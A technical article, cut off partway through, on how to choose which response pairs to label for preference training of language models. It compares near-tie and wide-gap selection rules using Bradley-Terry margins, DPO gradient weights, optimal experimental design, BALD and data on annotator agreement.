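# Choosing which response pairs to label for preference training: near ties or wide quality gaps

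## Preference pairs, margins and the two selection rules

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers generate two responses to the same prompt, ask an annotator which is better, and adjust the model to produce more text like the preferred one. The annotator can be a person, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is trained on earlier preference labels to score each response. The two responses and the label form a preference pair.

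Generating responses costs little, but labelling them costs much more, especially when it requires expert knowledge, as in medicine. A developer therefore tends to have far more candidate pairs than it can afford to label, and needs an acquisition rule, a formula for choosing which unlabelled pairs to send to the annotator. One such rule selects near ties, pairs whose responses look almost equally good. The opposite rule selects pairs whose responses look far apart in quality, such as the best and worst of several. Published experiments support both rules, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) examines when careful selection improves on random choice at all.

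### From labels to a trained policy

Labeling a single pair can take a lot of work. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, each between responses from two different language models. Three to five people independently rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and each wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. For the remaining pairs, they averaged the three ratings and rounded the result to a whole number.

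Experiments on selection rules seldom have the budget for this. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 as the annotator, after a check on 50 pairs in which GPT-4 repeated its verdict more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 60%. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used a reward model. The choice of annotator matters for near ties because people comparing two equally good responses may split evenly, whereas a fixed reward model returns the same winner every time, however small the difference in score.

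Most of the field turns scores into choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the chance that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response is preferred with probability 0.73, and if they differ by 3, with probability 0.95. Because the probabilities depend only on the difference, a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own, and adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities.

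The example used throughout is a prompt with four responses, A, B, C and D. A reward model predicts scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.4 and −1.5 for them, with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 0.3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these scores give A a 0.55 chance of beating B, 0.83 of beating C and 0.97 of beating D. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) obtains such scores and uncertainties by placing several small networks on top of one frozen model. The average of their outputs is the predicted score, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty.

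To train a reward model, developers minimise −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), averaged over the labelled pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. In the older procedure, they then use reinforcement learning to train the policy (the language model being improved) to produce high-scoring responses. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training.

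Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the known solution to the reinforcement-learning problem: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities,

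r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x),

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model and Z(x) the rescaling constant. Because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, it cancels when two responses to that prompt meet. What remains is the implicit reward, r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), which is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The DPO loss for one pair is the reward-model loss with this quantity put in:

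L = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ).

The gradient of this loss gives each pair a weight of σ( r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺) ). If the policy's implicit reward is 3.5 higher for the winner than for the loser, the weight is 0.03 and the pair barely changes the policy. If it is 3.5 higher for the loser, the weight is 0.97. If the two rewards differ by only 0.2, the weight is 0.45 or 0.55, depending on which response is labelled the winner. The same formula applies when training a reward model, using that model's own scores. Much of the case for each selection rule is based on these weights.

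### Four margins

Whether a pair is a near tie or a wide gap depends on how we measure the difference between its responses, and the literature uses at least four measures.

The true margin is the difference in quality that the annotators' preferences reflect. Nobody observes it, and even unlimited labels would reveal only its size relative to the noise in people's choices. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) let the noise scale q differ between prompts, so that the chance of preferring the better response becomes σ(true margin / q). A true margin of 2 on a prompt with q = 4 and a true margin of 0.5 on a prompt with q = 1 both produce a 62% majority, so no one could distinguish them from the votes alone.

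The explicit margin is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses, such as the 0.2 between A and B. It depends on which reward model is used. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) took the pairs that one strong reward model scored furthest apart among several responses. Some of these pairs were ambiguous under another reward model with a similar benchmark ranking.

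The implicit margin is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, which are computed from the policy's own probabilities. Log-probabilities add up over the words of a response, so length can affect the margin, and some researchers divide by length to correct for that. This correction considerably changed the order when Yang and colleagues ranked pairs across a whole collection of prompts.

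The judged gap is the difference in quality an annotator reports after reading both responses. It is unknown until the pair is labelled, and ordinary DPO uses only the direction of the preference, not its strength. The judged gap also depends on who is judging. In the data of Wang and colleagues, judgements on general, science and coding prompts cluster around "better" in one direction or the other, while those on multilingual prompts peak at a tie. A different vendor supplied the multilingual annotators and may have trained them to hedge more. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the models' responses differed less in quality.

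These measures can agree. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give the example of a user who proposes a sentence game and receives two cheerful, nearly identical acceptances. The explicit margin is 0.7 and the implicit margin 0.8, a near tie either way. In another of their pairs, on whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same thing, the margins are 6.9 and 6.3. (Their implicit figures use a length-normalised variant that needs no reference model, and they rescaled the explicit scores to a comparable range.)

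Yet before training, the Tabasco pair is also an exact tie by the standard DPO measure, because the policy and the reference model are identical and all implicit rewards and margins are therefore zero. A rule that relies on this margin cannot rank pairs until the policy has had some preference training, so Yang and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples before they began selecting. The measures still disagree after training. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had explicit margins of almost every size, including strongly negative ones.

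A disagreement in sign is harder to spot, because many rules use only the size of the margin. In one pair from Huang and colleagues, the prompt gives a film plot, asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and requests "No answer" if the text does not say. The text does not say, so "No answer" is correct. The reward model scored "Impis" 6.2 points above the correct refusal, while the policy's probabilities favoured the refusal by 5.5. Both margins are wide, but they have opposite signs. The true margin presumably has the same sign as the policy's.

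### What each rule selects, and why

The table below lists the six possible pairs in the running example. The last column combines the uncertainties of the two scores, assuming their errors are independent.

| Pair | Explicit margin | Predicted chance that the first response wins | Uncertainty of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| A-C | 1.6 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| A-D | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
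| B-C | 1.4 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| B-D | 3.3 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| C-D | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.04 |

The near-tie rule selects A-B. It comes from uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale (1994) introduced in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* for sorting news stories into categories. Their program trained a classifier, found the stories whose predicted probability of belonging to the category was closest to 0.5, had those labelled, and trained again. On AP newswire headlines, this cut the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of up to 500. The reduction is unlikely to be as large for preference labelling. The news categories covered only 0.07% to 0.5% of headlines, so a random sample contained hardly any examples of them, whereas preference pairs have no such rare class.

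A label on A-D will most likely match what the scores predict, whereas the label on A-B is nearly equally likely to go either way, so it is more informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) builds on the idea that pairs with small reward differences are the most ambiguous and hence the most informative to query. The next section measures that information using Fisher information. The weights in the DPO gradient also favor labeling near ties, since a near tie keeps a weight of about one half whichever response wins.

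But a probability near 0.5 can have two causes. The reward model may have seen too little data to rank the responses, in which case more labels will settle the order. Or the responses may be equally good, in which case annotators will keep disagreeing and each new label will be mostly noise. The size of a margin is therefore separate from its uncertainty. Zhao and Jun distinguish them by drawing a confidence interval around each margin and checking whether it contains zero. With intervals of two standard deviations, A-B runs from −0.5 to 0.9 and A-C from −0.4 to 3.6, so the order is uncertain in both pairs, even though A-C is not a near tie. A-D runs from 2.8 to 4.2, so its order is settled.

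The wide-gap rule selects A-D. In practice, this usually means sampling N responses and pairing the best with the worst, which is called best-versus-worst. A milder form, best-versus-random, pairs the best with a randomly chosen other response, so A would be paired with B, C or D with equal probability. The simplest argument for wide gaps is that their labels are more reliable. If the predicted scores are right, then under the Bradley-Terry model annotators would choose the weaker response in 45% of judgements on A-B but only 3% on A-D. Deng and colleagues add that noisy labels pull the learned reward towards zero, and that choosing pairs with large margins counteracts this.

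Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N widens the gaps and makes each comparison more informative, but reduces coverage. Responses from the middle of the range appear less often, and the comparisons connect the whole set less well. In the example, no number of labels on A-D would determine the order of B and C. Melikidze and colleagues start from a separate hypothesis, that a policy learns more from the relative difference between two responses than from how good either one is.

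Muldrew and colleagues also choose wide gaps, measured by the implicit margin, but they hope to catch the policy's confident mistakes rather than to get more reliable labels. If the implicit rewards favour A over D by 3.5 and the annotator prefers D, the pair enters training with a weight of 0.97. If the annotator agrees with the policy, which a well-calibrated policy should expect 97 times in 100, the weight is only 0.03. The method makes most sense early in training, when the implicit rewards still get many pairs wrong. It is worth checking which end of the ranking a study used before comparing results. *CoAct* (2026) lists the method of Muldrew and colleagues among its baselines but describes it as labelling the pairs with the lowest certainty, the reverse of the original.

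Neither rule selects a pair that contains C, the response with by far the least certain score. Both rules use the predicted margin without accounting for how uncertain that prediction is.

### Which pairs compete, and at what point

Yang and colleagues distinguish instance-level selection, which chooses among the responses to one prompt, from corpus-level selection, which chooses across many prompts. For instance-level selection, they sampled eight responses per prompt, which gives 28 possible pairs, and sent one pair to the annotator. Every prompt stays in the dataset, and the rule decides only which two of its responses the annotator compares. In corpus-level selection, which Muldrew and colleagues use, each prompt has a single pair, and the rule decides which prompts to keep.

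Corpus-level selection can therefore change what the training data covers as well as the size of the gaps. If simple prompts tend to produce similar responses, a near-tie rule will fill the dataset with simple prompts. Developers can also apply a different rule at each level, such as taking the closest pair for every prompt and then keeping only the prompts where even the closest pair is far apart. Saying only that small or large margins work better leaves out which of these comparisons the experiment made.

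Selecting pairs before labelling saves annotation money, but the selection has to rely on predictions. The popular best-versus-worst recipe often loses this saving, because the annotator must judge all N responses to find the best and worst. With the 30 candidates per prompt that Melikidze and colleagues generate, the annotator would judge 30 responses, compared with two if a rule picked the likely best and worst from predicted scores.

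Filtering after labelling can save computing time and may improve the trained model, but the developer has already paid for the labels. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators rated each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta trained both the reward model and the DPO policy on the two stronger grades and discarded pairs with similar responses. For the previous generation, *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than a million comparisons, and the share that annotators called negligibly better or unsure rose dramatically as the models improved. A developer who filters this way therefore discards a growing share of the labels it pays for.

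A label also gives the margin a sign. Before labelling, a selection rule can use only the size of the difference between two responses' scores, because nobody knows which response will be preferred. Once the pair is labelled, the rule can subtract the rejected response's score from the preferred one's, and the result may be negative. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the labelled pairs with the smallest signed implicit gap, so a pair at −4 ranks ahead of a pair at 0. Their selection thus favours both near ties and the confident mistakes that Muldrew and colleagues try to find before labelling by choosing large margins. Those mistakes count as large gaps before labelling and as small gaps afterwards, because their signed gap is negative.

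## What theory says one comparison is worth

The simplest way to value a label is by how hard it is to predict, as uncertainty sampling does. With only two possible outcomes, choosing the probabilities closest to 0.5 is the same as choosing the labels with the highest entropy. If p is the predicted chance that the first response wins, the entropy of the label in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

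Entropy peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5 and falls to zero as one response becomes certain to win. In the running example, the label on A-B has an entropy of 0.99 bits and the label on A-D only 0.19.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the label, but developers buy labels to learn about the responses' scores. An annotator who flipped a coin for every pair would produce labels with one bit of entropy each and no information about the responses. A useful measure has to relate the label to the scores.

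### Uncertain outcomes and different responses

Fisher information measures how sharply the log-probability of the data curves as a parameter moves away from its true value. When the curve is sharper, fewer parameter values fit the data well. The variance of any unbiased estimate is at least one divided by the information. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* bases most of its treatment of query selection on this measure.

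In the Bradley-Terry model, the first response wins with probability p = σ(m), where m is the true margin. The log-probability of the label is log σ(m) if the first response wins and log(1 − σ(m)) if it loses. Both have second derivative −p(1 − p) with respect to m, so one comparison carries p(1 − p) units of information about m. The maximum is 0.25, at an exact tie. A-B carries 0.248 and A-D only 0.028, so measuring the margin of A-D takes almost nine times as many labels as measuring that of A-B to the same precision.

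A reward model does not learn each margin separately, though. It learns weights that apply to every response, and a comparison helps if it narrows down those weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, work this out for a reward that is linear in some features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and response, and θ is the list of weights. In practice they take φ from the last layer of the reward model before its final output. If d is the difference between the two responses' features, the margin is θ·d, and the information from a set of pairs is

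I = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ.

This formula follows from the single-margin result by the chain rule. The inverse of I approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors. The Stanford course derives the same formula for DPO by treating the policy as log-linear in its last-layer features.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest for near ties, while the outer product ddᵀ is largest for responses with very different features. These criteria conflict only partly, because two responses can have very different features and still have similar scores. Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and warmth, each with a true weight of 1. The last column gives the total information, which is p(1 − p) times the squared length of d.

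| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in warmth | True margin | p(1 − p) | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.005 |
| Trade-off | 2.0 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0.248 | 1.79 |
| One response better on both | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 0.028 | 0.17 |

The near-duplicates and the trade-off have the same margin and label entropy, but the trade-off carries about 360 times as much information. The wide-gap pair carries about a tenth as much as the trade-off, but 35 times as much as the near-duplicates. Huang and colleagues describe two responses that both cheerfully accept a sentence game. These are close to near-duplicates, so an annotator's choice between them reveals very little about what the annotator values. A rule based only on margin size cannot distinguish such a pair from a real trade-off.

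### Choosing a whole set of pairs

The information about several weights is a matrix, so comparing two sets of pairs requires reducing each matrix to a single number. *Locally optimal designs for generalized linear models* (Idais, 2019) describes three common ways to do this. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which minimises the volume of the confidence region around the estimated weights. An A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the estimated weights, and an E-optimal design minimises the longest axis of the confidence region. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimality for reward models because it avoids inverting the matrix. D-optimal selection also did best in their experiments, which a later section covers.

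The D-optimal value of adding one more pair has a convenient form:

gain = log( 1 + p(1 − p) v ),

where v is the current variance of the pair's predicted margin. A pair is therefore worth labelling when its outcome is uncertain and its margin is poorly known. Applied to the running example, with a separate score for each response and independent errors, the formula gives the following.

| Pair | Explicit margin | Label entropy (bits) | p(1 − p) | Variance of the margin | D-optimal gain |
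|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.248 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| A-C | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.140 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| A-D | 3.5 | 0.19 | 0.028 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| B-C | 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.159 | 1.09 | 0.16 |
| B-D | 3.3 | 0.22 | 0.034 | 0.18 | 0.006 |
| C-D | 1.9 | 0.56 | 0.113 | 1.09 | 0.12 |

B-C ranks first, followed by the other two pairs that contain C, the response with the least certain score. Uncertainty sampling would choose A-B, which ranks fourth, and the wide-gap rule would choose A-D, which ranks last.

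The determinant also gives redundant comparisons a lower value. Once an annotator has labelled B-C, the variance of its margin falls, and a repeat is worth 0.14 instead of 0.16. Any other pair with a similar feature difference also loses value. This matters when a developer sends out pairs for labelling in batches, because the hundred pairs with the highest individual values may all provide the same information.

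Finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable, so developers approximate it. Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, repeatedly add the pair with the largest gain. For their objective, this greedy procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible total gain. They sped it up by using the overlap between pairs, which all draw on the same pool of items. Their version selected from more than 100 million candidate comparisons in under an hour, compared with over ten days for a simple implementation.

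Guo and colleagues also leave out p(1 − p) and maximise the determinant using feature differences alone. This is a sensible approximation before any preference training, when the model has no scores and can treat every pair as a tie. *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes* (2018) notes that the Bradley-Terry model then reduces to ordinary linear regression on the differences. The best pairs are then those that differ the most. In *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (2020), which replaces the logistic curve with a Gaussian one, designs whose pairs differ in every attribute are D-optimal when all choice probabilities are 0.5. But if the random parts of the utilities depend on each other in the way that paper models, designs whose pairs differ in fewer attributes do equally well.

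At the start, before any scores are available, theory recommends labeling pairs of responses with very different features. This does not amount to the wide-gap rule, because responses with very different features may be similar in quality, and without scores nobody knows which pairs have a large true margin.

### Where the margin of 2.4 comes from

There is one setting in which theory does favour a fairly wide gap in quality. Suppose the reward has a single feature with weight θ, and the developer can make the difference d between the two responses as large or small as it likes. The information about θ is d²p(1 − p). Because the margin is m = θd, this is proportional to

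m² σ(m) (1 − σ(m)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives m tanh(m/2) = 2, whose positive solution is m ≈ 2.40. At this value, the better response wins about 92% of the time. An exact tie provides no information here, because two responses with the same score have the same value of the only feature.

Transport researchers had a version of this dispute decades before language models. They ask travellers to choose between hypothetical journeys, such as a slow, cheap one and a fast, expensive one, to estimate how much people value time and money. The standard advice was to include marginal choices because they were thought to carry the most information, although one researcher had concluded in 1981 that choices near 50/50 were undesirable. In *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues derived the optimum for a two-attribute choice and arrived at the same equation,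 which gives a utility difference of 2.399 and choice probabilities of 0.917 and 0.083. They then tested the design on motorists' parking choices, where it outperformed a conventional one.

Labelling the widest available pair can yield little information, because past the optimal margin p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially while m² grows only quadratically. A margin of 0.2 provides 2% of the maximum information, 1 provides 45%, 3.5 provides 79%, 5 provides 38% and 8 provides 5%. Margins from about 1.1 to 4.5 provide at least half the maximum, but choosing the best and worst responses from a large pool could easily overshoot that range.

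The developer also needs to know θ to find a pair with a margin of 2.4, but θ is what the labels are meant to estimate. Idais describes the usual solution, which is to design for a best guess of θ and call the result locally optimal. If the true weight is twice the guess, a pair chosen for a margin of 2.4 has a true margin of 4.8 and provides 42% of the maximum information. If the true weight is half the guess, the pair provides 58%, and if it is three times the guess, 9%. Reward models trained on few labels can easily be wrong by this much, and the scale of their scores is often arbitrary.

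The larger problem is that the result concerns a single weight. If the developer already knows that more of the feature is better, it can order any two responses without labels and needs them only to learn how strongly annotators prefer the better one. A margin of 2.4 is best for measuring that strength, but the result doesn't show which pairs are best for learning what annotators value.

With more weights to learn, the optimal margin shrinks. Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, derived D-optimal designs for choices between products with several attributes. Most of the attributes follow a standard design, and one (price would be a natural choice) serves to set the response probabilities. Suppose there are K weights, two alternatives per choice, and one attribute that can vary without limit while the others vary independently over a fixed range. Every one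 of the K dimensions then suffers when p(1 − p) falls, but only one benefits from a wider margin. Maximising the determinant gives

m tanh(m/2) = 2/K.

For one weight, the best margin is again 2.4. It falls to 1.54 for two weights, where the better alternative wins 82% of the time, to 0.64 for ten (66%), and to 0.20 for a hundred (55%), the same as the margin of A-B.

Reward models have hundreds or thousands of last-layer features, so on this calculation the near-tie rule looks much better than it does in one dimension. But the calculation favors near ties because it assumes every pair can differ fully in all the other features. Responses that one model generates for the same prompt tend to be similar, so the pairs with the smallest margins may often be near-duplicates instead of trade-offs, where each response is better in different ways. The practical value of near ties depends on how many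 such trade-offs the pool contains.

### Two kinds of predicted tie

In the D-optimal formula, the variance of the margin distinguishes pairs of equally good responses from pairs the model cannot yet rank. There is a more direct way to tell them apart, which also works for models without linear features.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed measuring the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. They called the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. Given several versions of the model that all fit the existing labels, such as the members of an ensemble, the value of a label is

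h( average of the members' p ) − average of h( each member's p ).

The first term is the entropy of the overall prediction. BALD subtracts from it the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which ensemble member was right. The difference is the uncertainty that a label could resolve.

Suppose every member of an ensemble gives the first response a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The average prediction and each member's prediction then both have an entropy of 1 bit. The difference is zero, so the label gives no information about which member is right. Now suppose half the members give 0.95 and half give 0.05. The average is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the label is worth 0.71 bits. With milder disagreement, half at 0.7 and half at 0.3, the label is worth 0.12 bits. Uncertainty sampling scores all three pairs equally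 because the average prediction is 0.5 for each.

BALD also gives near-duplicates a value close to zero without a special rule. However the members weigh accuracy and warmth, they all give about 0.5 to two responses that are nearly the same. They may disagree sharply about a pair in which one response is more accurate and the other is warmer. In the running example, if the errors in the scores are Gaussian, a label on A-B is worth about 0.02 bits and a label on B-C about 0.11. This ranking is similar to the D-optimal one because, as Shen and colleagues point out, when the uncertainty about the weights is Gaussian, its entropy depends on the determinant of the covariance matrix, so reducing entropy leads back to D-optimality.

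Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD with Gaussian processes, a flexible statistical model, on artificial data, eight standard classification datasets and three regression datasets that they converted into preferences. One artificial dataset had a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes, where even a perfect model could not predict the labels. Selecting by entropy and selecting by a count of committee members' votes both did badly there, because neither method distinguishes noisy points from unfamiliar ones. On average over all the classification experiments, BALD needed less data than each of the eight rival methods to reach the same accuracy.

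On many of the real datasets, though, entropy did as well as BALD, which the researchers took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. If the scores fully determine the annotator's answer, the uncertainty that BALD subtracts is zero and the two methods are identical. Many experiments on language models use a fixed reward model as the annotator, so their labels contain no such noise. Theory suggests that uncertainty sampling will look better in these experiments than it would with human annotators. The reward model being trained may still be unable to reproduce the annotator's choices exactly, in which case some disagreement between the two will persist however many labels it receives.

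When people label the pairs, an even split is informative under the Bradley-Terry model because it shows that the true margin is close to zero. The calculations so far all assume that this model is right. Random label flips, which occur regardless of the margin, change the results. The next section covers how often annotators get close and wide pairs wrong.

BALD has practical limits too. It needs a realistic spread of models, and an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model may agree on a wrong answer because its members share the same features. It may also choose poorly at the beginning, which Houlsby and colleagues saw on a few datasets, so they suggested picking the first few points at random. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that the method was meant for labelling one point and retraining immediately, which takes too long with deep networks. Developers usually label a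 batch of the highest-scoring points instead, and BatchBALD scores the batch jointly so that it does not count the same information more than once.

### What the labels are for

The best pair to label also depends on whether the developer wants to know the score of every response, the order of the responses, or which one is best. These aims are easy to confuse, but they lead to quite different choices of pair.

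*The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) gives an almost complete account of the D-optimal designs for estimating the scores of four alternatives. Each alternative has its own score and there are no features, so no pair has a larger feature difference than another. The best design therefore depends only on how uncertain each outcome is and whether the comparisons connect all four alternatives. If the scores are equal, it divides the labels evenly among all six pairs. If the scores are far apart, it divides them evenly among the three pairs of neighbours in the ranking, and comparing all six pairs equally can require up to twice as many labels.

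The running example falls between these extremes. If the developer starts with no labels and treats the predicted scores as correct, the formulas of Kahle and colleagues assign 33% of the labels to C-D, 28% to A-B, 22% to B-C, 17% to A-C, and none to A-D or B-D. C-D gets the largest share because it is the only comparison used that connects D to the other responses. When the goal is accurate scores for every response, the design therefore includes the near tie and several moderate gaps but leaves out the widest ones.

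Ranking responses requires only the ratios between a reward model's weights, because doubling all the weights doubles every margin but leaves every ranking unchanged. Toner and colleagues draw the same distinction in transport. Forecasting traffic requires the actual weights on time and cost, whereas putting a monetary value on time requires only their ratio, and the most efficient design for one may not be the most efficient for the other. Near ties between very different responses are well suited to learning ratios. If annotators are evenly split between a response that is more accurate by 2 and one that is warmer by 1.8, accuracy and warmth must have nearly equal weights. An exact tie contains no information about the overall scale, but the wider margin of 2.4 would help estimate it.

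The scale of the rewards still matters in reinforcement learning, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty strength β. But developers usually tune β by trial and error anyway, so a reward model with the right ratios and the wrong scale may do little harm.

Finding the best response requires a different allocation again. D has practically no chance of being the best, so labeling C-D wastes money, although the D-optimal design for estimating all the scores puts a third of its labels there. The remaining question is whether B or C is better than A. If the errors are Gaussian and independent, B has a 29% chance of beating A on true score, and C has a 6% chance. Choosing A without checking loses, on average, about 0.07 points of reward because B might be better and 0.03 because C might be. These losses are small, so a developer who only needs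 a good response could reasonably buy no more labels for this prompt and spend the money on another.

Shen and colleagues defend the wide-gap rule by analogy with other fields, where researchers sometimes select extreme predictions when they want to find positive examples rather than train the most accurate classifier. Reward modelling might be similar, since its purpose is to obtain high-reward responses. The analogy is only partial, because labelling a likely positive example confirms that it is good, whereas labelling A-D confirms only that A is better than the worst response available, and B or C may be better still. The argument is stronger if the model's scores are so unreliable that D might in fact be the best, but then the large predicted margin is unreliable too.

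A reward model must also score responses that nobody has labelled. BALD and D-optimality reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, but *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that this can waste labels when the aim is good predictions, because some parameters may hardly affect the predictions that matter. The alternative is to value a label by how much it reduces uncertainty about those predictions, which requires deciding in advance what the model will have to predict. G-optimality, another classical criterion, similarly minimises the variance of predictions for a chosen set of new cases.

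That choice is difficult in preference training because the policy changes. The reward model will score responses from a later version of the policy, and those responses should be better on average than the ones available for labelling now. If most of them resemble A and B, distinguishing good responses from slightly better ones becomes more important, and a reward model trained mainly on pairs like A-D will have been trained on few such comparisons. If training instead pushes the policy towards strange responses that the reward model overrates, some labels on bad responses are needed to correct the scores.

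## How reliable labels are on close and wide pairs

The Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will split on close pairs and agree on wide ones. Annotators may also make mistakes unrelated to the quality gap, or choose arbitrarily when they see no difference. Both kinds of error make labels less informative, but they affect near ties and wide gaps differently.

### Agreement among people

Labels are easier to predict when annotators report a stronger preference. *Llama 2* reports how often Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the label on held-out helpfulness comparisons, and how often its separate safety reward model did so on held-out safety comparisons.

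| Annotator's grade | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

At the lowest grade, both models do little better than chance. Annotators also agree more often on the more distinct pairs, according to the same report. A reward model can miss differences that people see reliably, so the accuracies don't show how much of the failure comes from the labels. They do limit how common careless errors can be. If annotators recorded the wrong answer at random in a fraction e of comparisons, no model could predict more than 1 − e of the labels on average. Random errors can therefore affect at most about 6% of the "significantly better" safety labels and 19% of the helpfulness labels with that grade.

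Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) measured agreement directly in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, using the rating procedure that HelpSteer3-Preference later adopted. The scale had no zero, because the team wanted annotators to look closely at small differences instead of calling the responses equal. Their measure was a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings. It rose to 0.843 after the team removed outlying ratings and the 10% of pairs where even the closest three ratings were too far apart. It rose to 0.878 after they dropped another 22% of pairs because the average rating rounded to zero.

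The higher figures measure agreement only among the ratings kept after filtering, so they are weak evidence of how often annotators agree before it. Keeping the three most similar of five ratings would increase agreement even if people rated at random. Wang and colleagues also filtered the ratings before calculating the kappa of 0.890 they report for HelpSteer3-Preference.

The same filter complicates an otherwise careful test by Khorasani and colleagues. They held out one HelpSteer3 annotator's vote at a time, kept the cases where the remaining annotators agreed on a direction, and checked whether the held-out vote matched. Across 7,165 votes, it matched 96.4% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and every time when it was higher. But the dataset keeps a pair only if its three ratings lie within two points of each other. If either of the other annotators chose 2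 or 3, an opposing vote would break that limit, so opposing votes can appear in the data only when all three people said "slightly better". The test confirms that people disagree about weak preferences, but it can't measure how much less they disagree about strong ones.

Annotators sometimes have a consistent preference between two close responses. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale before comparing pairs. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A developer who discards pairs with equal ratings as ties would therefore lose many pairs that people can rank.

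Agreement can be low overall when the material is subjective. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) tested pairs of arguments and found that two people chose the same argument only 52% to 58% of the time, depending on the subset. People agreed more often when an AI judge's earlier comparisons had placed the two arguments far apart.

Published agreement rates also depend on how researchers handle ties. *Style Over Substance* (2023) reports that a widely cited figure of about 80% agreement between AI judges and people leaves out ties and inconsistent votes. Agreement was about 60% when these were included.

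### Disagreement that is not error

Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two datasets: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each, and the unfiltered version of HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators on both sides had significant preferences in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

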